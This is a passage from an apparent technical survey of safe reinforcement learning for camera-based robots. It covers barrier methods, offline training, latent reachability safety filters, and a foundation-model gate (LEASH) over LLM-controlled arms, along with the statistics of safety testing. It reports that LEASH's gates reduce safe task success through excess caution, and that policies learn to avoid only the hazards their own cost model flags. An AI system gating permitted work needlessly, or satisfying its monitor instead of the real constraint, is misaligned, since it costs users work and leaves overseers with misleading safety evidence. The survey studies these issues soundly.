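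With noisy measurements, LB-SGD uses a cautious estimate of α and takes more measurements as the margin shrinks. The proof shows that, with high probability, every point it tries satisfies the constraint if the algorithm starts safely inside the limit and has valid bounds on the noise and on M. The review *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) likewise attributes the guarantee to these conditions combined with the step-size rule.

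Without access to gradients, LB-SGD needs on the order of p²/ε⁷ measurements to bring a policy with p parameters within ε of a stationary point, where no small change improves the reward without breaking the constraint. Doubling p therefore quadruples the measurements, which is much slower growth than the exponential worst case for safe Bayesian optimisation. In experiments, LB-SGD solved high-dimensional problems that a version of safe Bayesian optimisation designed for high dimensions struggled with. But a stationary point may be far from the best policy, and halving ε takes 128 times as many measurements.

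ActSafe's image policy has 750,000 parameters, so p² is more than 500 billion. An agent with a learned world model avoids this factor by calculating gradients through the model, as LAMBDA does.

#### CERL

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) combines LB-SGD with an ensemble of image-based world models. Its agent, CERL, evaluates a policy in each model and uses the highest predicted cost in the barrier. The printed formula subtracts the logarithm, which is correct when minimising a loss but would draw the policy towards the constraint limit when maximising reward.

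The CERL experiments used three tasks with the Point robot, more obstacles than usual, a cost budget of 25 and five seeds. CERL was the only method whose measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training. LAMBDA and Constrained Policy Optimization took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to bring their cost within it. CERL's final reward was slightly below LAMBDA's on the goal task. Each cost measurement is an average over ten episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded 25.

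CERL and LAMBDA estimate uncertainty differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the barrier. In the later ActSafe experiments, As and colleagues isolated it by replacing LB-SGD with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian while keeping the same warm-up. Without the barrier, the agent earned slightly more reward but no longer satisfied the constraint throughout learning.

CERL has no formal guarantee because it could not verify the safe start, the smoothness or the absence of bias in the gradient estimates. A biased cost estimate is particularly dangerous. With a budget of 25, if the estimate is 10 too low, a policy with a true cost of 26 appears to have a cost of 16, and the barrier gives cost a weight of only η/9. CERL also limits only the expected total cost, and it improves the policy within its safe set without deliberately exploring to enlarge that set. ActSafe added this exploration.

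### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from recordings, so the agent takes no new actions during training and causes no new violations. But collecting the recordings may already have caused violations, and gaps in the data carry over to the policy.

Suppose the recordings show a robot braking or turning left in front of hazards but never turning right. The safety critic then has to estimate the safety cost of turning right without any examples. If the estimate is too low, training favours that action, and no new experience corrects the mistake. Offline methods therefore usually penalise departures from recorded behaviour. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), for example, first trains a generative model to imitate that behaviour. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues,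 2025) describes why the penalty's strength is hard to set. A weak penalty leaves overestimated values in place, while a strong one makes the policy copy the data, including poor decisions.

Familiar parts of a scene can also appear in unfamiliar combinations. A robot may have seen many goals and many hazards, but never a hazard directly between itself and a goal. *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) identifies such combinations of reward-related and cost-related information as a cause of unsafe behaviour at test time, and proposes learning the two kinds of information separately.

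Zhu, Ying and Wei argue in *Divide and Conquer* that a method should train differently on safe and unsafe states. Their method, SEVPO, learns deliberately high estimates of future cost and uses them to identify safe states. In those states, it maximises reward under the constraint and selectively keeps the policy close to the data. Elsewhere, it ignores reward and looks for the lowest-cost way out. SEVPO therefore gives a robot a useful objective even after it has entered a hazard, where a method that requires a safe action in every state may have none available.

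Zhu and colleagues report high reward and low cost compared with earlier offline methods on datasets of varying quality. They also used only offline data to train a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to move through changing environments, and they present this as evidence that SEVPO could be useful for safety-critical robots. A hardware trial is a harder test than a benchmark, but success in one is evidence of safety only in conditions similar to those the robot faced.

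People can deliberately collect some of the data that ordinary, careful operation would rarely produce. In *SEVI* (2026), operators remotely steer a real robot back from positions close to failure, and these recordings are used to train a separate recovery policy offline.

Further training on the robot can fill other gaps, but it reintroduces the risk. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) does this with an image-based world model because offline policies generalise poorly to unseen situations. *Marvel* (2024) points out that offline training doesn't provide a precise starting value for the Lagrange multiplier, λ, that some methods use. If the policy needs λ = 0.2 to stay within budget and online training starts with λ = 0, the first updates give cost no weight and can undo the safe behaviour learned offline.

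A change of budget is a problem even if the environment stays the same. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, addresses this by switching between policies at deployment instead of retraining.

### Training in a simulator first

In a simulator, a robot can enter hazards thousands of times without damaging anything, and these simulated crashes provide violation labels that would be expensive or dangerous to collect in reality. The policy, the world model and the ability to recognise hazards can all carry over to the real robot, as long as the simulator reproduces what they depend on.

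Small physical differences can still make a policy unsafe. Suppose a simulated robot needs 75 cm to stop and learns to start braking 80 cm from a hazard. If the real brakes are 20% weaker, the robot needs 75/0.8 ≈ 94 cm and ends up 14 cm inside the hazard. Differences in lighting or floor texture could also make the policy unsafe by causing the cost model to fail to detect the hazard.

As and colleagues imitated this transfer by training ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulation and then moving it to another with different motor gearing or floor damping. The agent adapted safely with both the barrier and the penalty for model disagreement, but not always without them. The penalty sometimes reduced reward. Only one physical property changed between the simulations, so the test provides little evidence about transfer when the camera images change too.

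A common precaution is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact set of values. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) used it to train policies with different values of a risk parameter α, then ran them on a real Unitree Go2. The policy with α = 0.05 took shorter steps and failed to climb a ramp in 30% of attempts. The policy with α = 0.25 had the highest success rate, and most of its failures came from drifting off the ramp. The paper also tested an algorithm that chooses between such policies on the robot. This needs far less real experience than training from scratch, but the algorithm still has to run a poor policy on the robot before it can learn to avoid it.

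### Choosing a route

The choice of route depends mainly on what the designer already has. The table lists what each route needs and the likely result without it.

| Route | What it needs | If the requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process expansion | A safe starting policy, few state variables or settings, and valid smoothness bounds | Confidence intervals are too narrow, and the agent tries an unsafe policy that it has classified as safe |
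| ActSafe with images | A warm-up in which violations are tolerable, and an ensemble that disagrees where it is wrong | All the models miss the same hazard, so the pessimistic cost estimate is too low |
| Log barrier | A starting policy within budget and accurate cost estimates | An update crosses the limit, where the barrier is undefined |
| Fixed dataset | Recordings that cover the task, its hazards and ways to avoid them | The policy chooses unfamiliar actions whose costs the critic has guessed |
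| Simulator | Realistic dynamics, hazards and images | The first real episodes contain violations that never occurred in simulation |

A log barrier works particularly badly when the initial policy exceeds the cost budget. With a cost of 26 and a budget of 25, the weight η / (d − J_c) is −η, so an update that used the gradient formula without checking the margin would reward the policy for incurring more cost. An implementation therefore needs a separate rule for this case, such as minimising cost alone until the policy is back within budget.

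The routes can also be combined. As and colleagues suggest obtaining ActSafe's initial safe policies from a simulator or demonstrations, and the agent can then use pessimism and a barrier as it learns on the robot. If the designer has no simulator, demonstrations or other safe policy, the remaining option is a supervised warm-up where violations do little harm, such as in a padded test area with the robot's speed limited.

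## Checking and correcting actions at run time

A trained policy can still choose a dangerous action, especially in situations that were rare in training. A safety filter checks each proposed action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that would lead to a violation. The filter doesn't depend on how the action was chosen, so the same one can work with a learned policy, a planner or a person steering the robot remotely.

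Checking only the next state can detect danger too late for a robot with momentum to stop. Suppose a robot 3 m from a wall moves 2 m per step and can cut its speed by 1 m per step before each move. If it brakes now, it moves 1 m, then stops 2 m from the wall. If it waits one step, it is 1 m from the wall, which a next-state check accepts because the robot hasn't hit the wall. But even if it then brakes, it moves another metre and hits the wall.

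The safety value introduced earlier looks further ahead. For dynamics without randomness it is

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) )

Here z is the state, f(z, a) is the next state after action a, and the margin ℓ(z) is positive in a safe state and zero or negative in a violation. If V(z) is zero or negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a violation, and the state is unrecoverable. Control engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. For the wall, with ℓ as the distance in metres, it gives:

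| Distance | Speed per step | ℓ | V | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m | 3 | 2 | Stops 2 m away |
| 2 m | 1 m | 2 | 2 | Stops 2 m away |
| 1 m | 1 m | 1 | 1 | Stops 1 m away |
| 1 m | 2 m | 1 | 0 | Hits the wall |

The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would produce and accepts the action if V is positive there. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. If the policy always proposes to keep its speed, the filter brakes at 3 m because the next state would have V = 0, when it would be too late to intervene. At 2 m it lets the robot continue at the lower speed, and at 1 m it brakes again.

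### Unknown dynamics with a measured state

The calculation needs f and ℓ, and the camera robot has neither. Some methods do not need a formula for the dynamics if the robot can measure a state of only a few variables, such as its position and speed.

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr consider limits that are linear inequalities, such as a maximum height for a robot arm. They place a buffer zone in front of the limit and force the policy to be affine there, meaning that its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables. If the dynamics are also nearly affine in the zone, they only need to check that the robot backs away from the limit fast enough at each corner of the zone.

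*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, by Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, uses recorded movements to compute a set containing every state that a plan could lead to. If this set overlaps an obstacle, the method adjusts the plan.

*Sablas*, by Qin, Sun and Fan, trains a controller together with a barrier function, a score that must stay positive for the system to remain safe. The method takes the outcome of each action from the black-box system and the gradient from a rough differentiable model.

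The implicit safe set algorithm of Zhao, He and Liu tries candidate actions in a simulator and picks a safe one close to the action the policy proposed. It measures safety from the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed. They report no violations in Safety Gym, even during training, but their agent had distance measurements rather than images.

| Method | What it assumes | Why images remove it |
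|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | A constraint of known linear form, and deterministic dynamics | A hazard has no linear formula in pixels, and a box of 12,288 pixel values has 2^12,288 corners |
| Black-box reachability | Measured states, bounded noise and obstacles of known shape | A set of possible images gives no positions to compare with an obstacle |
| Sablas | A simulator to run, and states labelled safe or dangerous | The rough model would have to predict how the whole image changes |
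| Implicit safe sets | A deterministic simulator to query from the robot's present state | One image does not determine the state in which to start the simulator |

A latent world model replaces some of these. The filter uses the latent state instead of the measured one, and it can query the model as it would a simulator. Errors in the model therefore affect every check.

### Reachability in latent space

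Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a world model's transition model as f and a learned classifier as ℓ. They train the classifier on labelled images by minimising

average over safe images of max(0, m − ℓ(z)) + average over unsafe images of max(0, m + ℓ(z))

The positive number m stops the classifier from giving every state a score of zero. Each class has its own average, so both classes count equally no matter how rare violations are.

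The latent state in their first experiment has 544 numbers, far too many for a table of values. A network therefore learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded image and ends after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data. The training equation adds a discount γ just below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min( ℓ(z), max over actions of E[V(z′)] )

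The undiscounted equation has false solutions. For example, V = −100 everywhere satisfies it if ℓ never falls below −100. Discounting removes these solutions but makes some unrecoverable states look safe. For instance, with γ = 0.9, the state 1 m from the wall at a speed of 2 gets a value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A filter that uses the discounted value therefore needs a threshold slightly above zero.

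One test used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer, by at most 1.25 radians per second. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. If it heads straight for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, it must start turning about 52 cm, or roughly ten time steps, before the edge. The world model learned from 2,000 sequences of random driving, with camera images and the car's heading as inputs. The safety labels came from the simulator's true state.

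A real robot arm lifted an open bag of sweets without spilling them while the filter corrected a human operator's movements. The filter still worked with bags of other colours and a changed background. Nakamura and colleagues report 63.6% fewer failures than with an imitation-trained policy alone. They acknowledge that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and classifier. That assurance would not cover a violation that the sensors cannot show, such as the overheating wax.

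### Barrier functions from images

A barrier function replaces the search for the best future action with a condition on each step. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, train a function B that should be positive in safe latent states and negative in unsafe ones. It should also satisfy

B(z′) − B(z) + αB(z′) > 0

where z′ is the expected next state under the current policy. If α is simply a positive number, this means B(z′) > B(z)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and B = 3, the next value must be above 2 and the one after that above 1.33, so B never reaches zero. If the robot is already in a hazard with B = −3, the next value must be above −2, which pushes it back towards safety.

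Zhan and colleagues add a penalty to the policy's training whenever a condition fails. Nothing overrides the policy at run time, so the method trains a safer policy rather than filtering its actions. They also state that partial observability rules out a formal guarantee. On all six SG6 tasks, their agent ended with a lower cost than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, and it had fewer violations during training on all but PointGoal2. Its reward was generally similar to theirs. On PointPush1, where the box blocks the camera, all three model-based agents had similarly low rewards, and the model-free agents in the comparison had higher ones.

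*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a learned barrier to filter actions at run time, based on image observations. The filter is meant to keep the robot in situations like those in the training data, but according to the paper, solving the filter's optimisation problem at each step does not guarantee this.

A barrier B trained this way depends on the current policy, so it may no longer meet its conditions if the policy changes. V depends on the best available actions, so it stays the same as long as the dynamics and the constraint do.

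### Hazards missing from the data

A world model may predict a harmless outcome for a hazard that is absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a simulated car and a world model whose training data omit any entry into one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulates the car driving into that region, it predicts that the car jumps to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions can wrongly classify the region as safe.

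Seo and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the transition rather than checking whether the predicted state looks familiar, because the false prediction is itself a familiar, safe state. They use an ensemble in which each member predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is zero when all members predict the same distribution, even a wide one, because the spread then comes from chance in the outcome. It is large when the members predict narrow distributions in different places because they lack data.

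They then replace the margin with

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where κ is a positive scale and ε is the largest acceptable uncertainty. This margin is negative in a known violation and also wherever u exceeds ε. The safety value computed from it steers the robot away from states that lead unavoidably to either. As with any ensemble, u stays small if all the members make the same wrong prediction.

#### Setting the threshold

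Seo and colleagues choose ε by conformal calibration, which uses held-out scores to set a threshold that a new score will stay within with a chosen probability. Suppose there are 19 held-out scores and the threshold is the largest of them. If a new score is exchangeable with these, meaning that all orderings of the 20 are equally likely, it exceeds the other 19 with probability at most 1/20, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least 95%. The same reasoning gives the position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the earlier threshold rules. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model, because a poor model gets a looser threshold.

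Steps within one trajectory are not exchangeable because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore give each recorded trajectory a single score, a high quantile of its uncertainties, and assume that the trajectories are drawn independently from the same source as the training data.

The filter therefore classifies familiar transitions as familiar with at least the chosen probability. This limits one kind of false alarm, but it sets no minimum on the share of unfamiliar hazards that the filter detects. Seo and colleagues could not estimate that share because they had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions. They tested the filter on three image-based tasks, including one in which a person remotely controlled a robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. They report that it prevented failures despite gaps in the training data.

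### A constraint given as an image

The constraint in these filters is fixed during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal and colleagues) instead trains one safety value V(z; z_c) for many constraints, where z_c encodes the user's image of the situation to avoid. Training treats randomly chosen recorded images as the situation to avoid. At run time, the filter overrides any action whose predicted next state has a value at or below a calibrated threshold.

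They tested this with a simulated car and 50 constraint images. For the last column below, they started the safety policy from 250 states where a safe route existed.

| Filter | Unrecoverable states accepted | Safe states rejected | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state, fixed obstacle | 3.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% |
| Images, fixed obstacle | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
| *AnySafe* | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
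| *AnySafe* without its similarity network | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

The first two columns come from the reported false-positive rate and recall. Together with the reported precision, these imply about 3.6 positive cases for every negative one, which fits the car's arena only if "positive" means safe. A false positive is then an unrecoverable state that the filter accepts. The last filter accepts nearly half of the unrecoverable states, yet its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.933. Nakamura and colleagues' headline F1 of 0.984 may therefore also need to be read with caution.

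Calibration can change the size of the forbidden region without retraining. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m. Despite these averages, the car still entered the region in 19 of the 250 runs with the largest radius.

On a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, *AnySafe* kept the objects outside the forbidden distance in more than 98% of measurements. It also recognised a forbidden region between two regions for which Agrawal and colleagues had trained separate filters, although none of those filters recognised it. However, the method handles only constraint images like those in the world model's training data, and its similarity network needs detailed labels.

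### A tube around the plan

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath and colleagues build the safety check into the planner. They plan a path in latent space together with feedback rules that correct deviations from it. Around each planned state, they compute the set of states that the calibrated prediction errors could produce. These sets form a tube along the path.

A plan passes only if every state in the tube is safe. If a safe state must score at least 0.3 on the constraint classifier and the tube could lower the score by 0.5, the planned state must score at least 0.8. Feedback keeps the tube narrow by counteracting errors before they grow. A smaller stretch per step has a similar effect in the earlier error bound.

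Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state and the actions stay inside the tube for all T steps of the plan. It assumes that each prediction error during use is exchangeable with the calibration errors. The tube uses a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, and the calibrated error set doesn't include the error of that approximation.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three tasks. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to stay below 9 cm while moving a cube, and two arms had to carry a rope over a bump. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe, then the percentage that also reached the goal.

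| Method | Jointed arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with tubes | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 100 / 89 |
| Same planner without tubes | 100 / 97 | 31 / 28 | 69 / 61 |
| Latent reachability filter | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 |
| Planner without constraints | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 54 |

The cube result is good evidence for the tubes, because the first two planners use the same models and the same limits on unfamiliar latent states. The comparison with the reachability filter is weaker evidence, because Nath and colleagues trained their own version of the filter on their latent model, and its failure may not carry over to the original. On the rope task, 13 of 35 runs with this filter were safe, compared with 19 without a filter. That difference could be chance, but a filter with a poor safety value can replace a safe action with an unsafe one.

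Two practical conditions would be hard for the camera robot to meet. The constraint classifier learned from balanced sets of images that the simulator labelled using a known rule. Planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step, whereas the simulated tasks ran at 20 to 50 steps per second. This was possible because the simulator can be paused during planning, which isn't an option with a moving robot. The real-robot rope trials used the planner without safety constraints.

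### When the probability statement lapses

The three calibrated methods attach their probabilities to different events:

| Method | What the probability covers | What can still cause a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware filter | Recognising a familiar transition as familiar | An unfamiliar hazard on which the ensemble agrees |
| *AnySafe* | Recognising a state that resembles the forbidden image | An error in the learned safety value |
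| *Pixels to Proofs* | Staying inside the latent tube for one plan | A hazard that the latent state or the classifier misses |

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the second row. They calibrate the similarity measure but apply the threshold to the safety value, assuming that the error from learning that value is small.

All three probabilities are averages over situations like those in the calibration data. A filter that misses 5% of violations overall could miss every violation in one dark corner. The filter also changes the situations the robot meets. If the calibration data show a policy driving straight ahead and the filter makes the robot swerve, the states after the swerve may have larger prediction errors than any in the calibration data. Both this change and different lighting can break exchangeability.

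Calibrating on training data can also make the tube too narrow, because the measured errors would be too small. According to the appendix of *Pixels to Proofs*, the calibration transitions came from the same expert recordings that trained the models, so the two sets may overlap.

A guarantee for one plan also weakens over an episode. With a 10% failure probability for a ten-step plan, the method allows 1% per step. Over 100 steps this adds up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing for the whole episode. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the calibration's error rate to 40%. The perfect safety record there is therefore an experimental result, far better than the theorem guarantees.

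### A foundation model as the filter

A filter can also work without learned dynamics. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) protects robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its constraint is a written policy of 13 rules, including one against carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry. A collision detector would not catch a robot that smoothly lowers a phone into a bowl of water.

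By default, a separate fast model called Jev receives the rules, the instruction, the current camera images, the robot's state and its last five actions. It returns a safety score between 0 and 1 at three gates:

1. The task gate checks the instruction before planning and can end the task.
2. The action gate checks each proposed action and blocks it if the score is 0.5 or lower.
3. The commit gate pauses a longer movement before the gripper opens or pours, and blocks that operation if the score is 0.3 or lower.

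If the second or third gate blocks an action, the planning model has to propose another or stop. Zhu and colleagues first used GPT-6 Luna, a general model, as the judge, but each check took about 20 seconds. With Jev as the judge, the average run for two of the planning models lengthened only from 245 to 249 seconds.

The tests covered 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and 13 tasks with a real robot arm, with one run each. People judged every run. "Harm" includes potential harm, such as moving a knife over someone's hand.

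| Planning model | Harm in simulation, without → with LEASH | Harmful real runs out of 13, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

The share of runs that were both safe and successful also rose for every model, so the reduction in harm did not come simply from refusing to act. But after 13 runs without harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

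The experiment also can't show how much the gates contributed, because LEASH gives the planning model the safety rules as well, while the baseline has neither rules nor gates. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, and the strongest planning models refused the rest themselves. Zhu and colleagues judged a full test of each component too expensive. The most informative addition would have been a baseline with the rules but no gates.

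For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, more than 99.9% of the actions that the gates approved were safe. These models rarely proposed harmful actions once they had the rules, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the gates detect them. Blocked actions never ran, so they have no label and the gates' false-alarm rate is unknown. The system as a whole shows signs of excess caution. On simulated tasks that required remembering earlier instructions, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm with or without LEASH, but its safe success rate fell from 67% to 49% with LEASH. On the real arm, four of the five models failed the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a knife.

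The gates don't check whether a safe action will remain available after the proposed one. This matters less for an arm that can hold still while the planning model replans. But blocking an action doesn't protect the robot 3 m from the wall unless something else applies the brakes. Even with an arm, a hazard can appear after the action gate has approved a long movement, and the commit gate checks only gripper opening and pouring. In simulated tasks where a hand or an animal suddenly got in the way, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 8 of 45 runs without LEASH and 9 of 45 with it.

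## Testing whether the trained agent is safe

To test a trained agent, researchers run it without further learning, together with its safety filter if it has one, and record how often it breaks the constraint. For each trained agent, As and colleagues averaged the cost over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. An average over so few episodes can make an unsafe agent look safe.

### What each measure hides

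These three policies have the same average cost, which equals the usual budget of 25:

| Cost per episode | Average | Episodes over budget | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 0% | 25 |
| 0 in half of the episodes, 50 in the rest | 25 | 50% | 50 |
| 0 in 39 episodes out of 40, 1,000 in the other | 25 | 2.5% | 1,000 |

The share of episodes over budget makes the third policy look much better than the second, even though the third violates the constraint throughout one in 40 episodes. The worst episode in a test reveals this only if the test includes one of those episodes. A test of ten episodes includes none with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, and the measured average is then zero. The worst episode also tends to be worse in tests with more episodes, which makes tests of different lengths hard to compare. The average over the worst 5% of episodes avoids that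 problem, but takes many episodes to estimate. For the third policy, it is 500.

As and colleagues also report the cost regret, which is the cost rate over all of training and can differ greatly from the cost of the final policy. Suppose an agent stands still for 900,000 steps and then spends 10% of the next 100,000 in hazards. Its cost regret is 0.01, or 10 per episode, but its current policy has a cost of 100 per episode. Cost regret also leaves out the evaluation episodes, which could do just as much damage on a real robot.

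With a 0/1 cost, one 25-step crossing counts the same as 25 separate one-step touches. Wang and colleagues recommend counting events separately from their duration, and reporting how severe they were and how often they occurred per episode, kilometre or hour, for example. A test should also report task success and how often the filter stopped the robot.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose each episode contains a violation with probability p, independently of the others. All n episodes in a test are then clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

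p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n.

| Clean episodes | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, or about 4,700 episodes if the test plan allows one. At two minutes per episode, 3,000 episodes on a real robot take 100 hours. Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't shorten the test, because neighbouring steps are nearly the same situation. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps each are far from 10,000 independent trials.

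A measured average cost is uncertain too. If a policy incurs a cost of 50 in 60% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, its true average is 30. Over ten episodes, it still has a 37% chance of averaging 25 or less and so passing a test with a limit of 25.

Most papers repeat training with several random seeds. As and colleagues used five per task and Hogewind and colleagues three, which gives 50 and 30 evaluation episodes respectively. Each seed produces a different policy, so the pooled episodes describe the training method rather than the one policy that someone will install on a robot. Even if longer tests proved all five policies safe, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe one, or up to 63% with three seeds.

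In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much results vary between seeds by training each algorithm in their benchmark 20 times on eight simulated tasks. The 95% confidence interval of the final score had a half-width of about 40% of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. If an average cost of 20 had the same relative uncertainty, the interval with three seeds would run from 12 to 28, which is too wide to tell whether the agent meets a budget of 25. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to have similar scores. They chose to use ten seeds and 128 evaluation episodes.

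Testing many versions of a policy and reporting the best one also makes the policy look safer than it is. Suppose 20 saved versions all violate the constraint in 20% of episodes. Each has an 11% chance of completing ten test episodes without a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 90%. The chosen version therefore needs a final test on new episodes.

A tester can reduce the number of episodes needed by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose a hazard appears round a corner in 10% of ordinary episodes. If the robot passes 300 staged encounters without a violation, its failure rate in such encounters is below 1%, so they contribute less than 0.1% to the overall rate. Showing this with ordinary episodes would have taken about 3,000. But the calculation depends on knowing how common the situation is, and it doesn't cover violations in other situations.

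### Why the cost model cannot be the judge

The agent's own cost model is an unreliable safety test, although it is the most convenient one on a real robot because it can label every step automatically. The problem is that the policy has learned to avoid whatever the model flags. Suppose the model detects 95 of 100 hazards and the policy learns to avoid all 95. Any remaining violations happen at the other five, so the cost model records no violations.

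A second network trained on the same labels may make the same mistakes, and an alarm that sounds late would mislabel the test data as it did the training data. It is better to judge safety using information that was not used in training, such as the robot's position on a measured floor plan, tracked by an overhead camera, or the assessments of people watching video. Simulated benchmarks avoid much of this problem because the simulator can calculate the constraint function from the true state.

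*HazardArena* (2026) ran 100 trials on a real robot arm for each combination of model, training method and instruction. An experimenter watched synchronised video from wrist and external cameras and sorted each trial into one of four categories. The "intent" category covers trials in which the arm begins a hazardous movement and then stalls, which would count as safe if only completed violations were recorded.

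People miss violations too. If they notice 80% of them, 3,000 episodes with no recorded violations limit the true rate to 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The tester can estimate the share people notice by mixing recordings of staged violations into the videos. If a second person labelled some of the videos without knowing which method controlled the robot, this would show how much the result depends on one person's judgement.

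### Testing under changed conditions

An agent that passes a safety test in familiar conditions may fail when the lighting changes. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tests this with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that drives through a cluttered room using a forward-facing colour camera. The paper compares two ways of training a vision-language-action model. SafeVLA uses a Lagrange multiplier, while ShieldVLA learns a safety value, then trains the policy for reward where that value is high and for recovery where it is low.

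After training, they tested both policies, without letting either adapt, with obstacles in colours the robot had not seen, with dim or warm lighting, or with both changes. Each variant had 200 episodes. "Safe success" is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal without any violation.

| Condition | SafeVLA safe success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA safe success | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
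| As in training | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| New colours | 29% | 22.6 | 51% | 7.8 |
| New lighting | 30% | 22.7 | 59% | 5.7 |
| Both | 30% | 22.7 | 51% | 10.7 |

Safe success changed little, but with both changes the average cost rose by about 55% for each method. Reporting only safe success would have hidden this increase. ShieldVLA remained clearly safer because its cost was lower to begin with.

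Tayal and Nambi suggest that the learned safety value becomes more cautious with unfamiliar images and steers the policy towards recovery. That doesn't fit their description of the method, which uses the safety value only during training. Their comparison with SafeVLA is also incomplete, because they trained ShieldVLA with three seeds but give only single results for SafeVLA.

A change in the dynamics can be just as harmful. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to manage the blood glucose of simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke them on new patients. Adding a filter with a learned dynamics model increased the time that glucose stayed in the target range by 13–14% for the strongest algorithms.

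*When World Models Lie* (2026) tested safety filters in 480 runs on a real robot that could throw a tomato out of a pan. The world model had learned from recordings of 350 successful and 150 failed runs. In conditions like those in the recordings, every filter prevented many failures. When the filters received out-of-date images, UNISafe, the uncertainty-aware filter by Seo and colleagues, responded too weakly. The paper suggests that an old image leads to a wrong prediction that still resembles the training data. The runs replayed fixed sequences of commands, so they did not test a policy that reacts to the filter's corrections.

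Most real-robot tests are much smaller. *SafeDojo* reports a 70% safe success rate over 50 trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

A large gap between what the world model predicted and what happened shows that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate model, a changed environment, a faulty sensor and an attack can all produce the same gap. Finding the cause requires a recording of the images, latent states, predictions, actions and independent safety labels from the failed episodes. The checks below start with the ones that take the least effort.

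| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | Repeat the test in the training conditions | The agent passes |
| Hazard missing from the latent state | Train a probe to locate hazards, and apply it to the latent states just before the violation | The probe fails, but a probe with an extra sensor succeeds |
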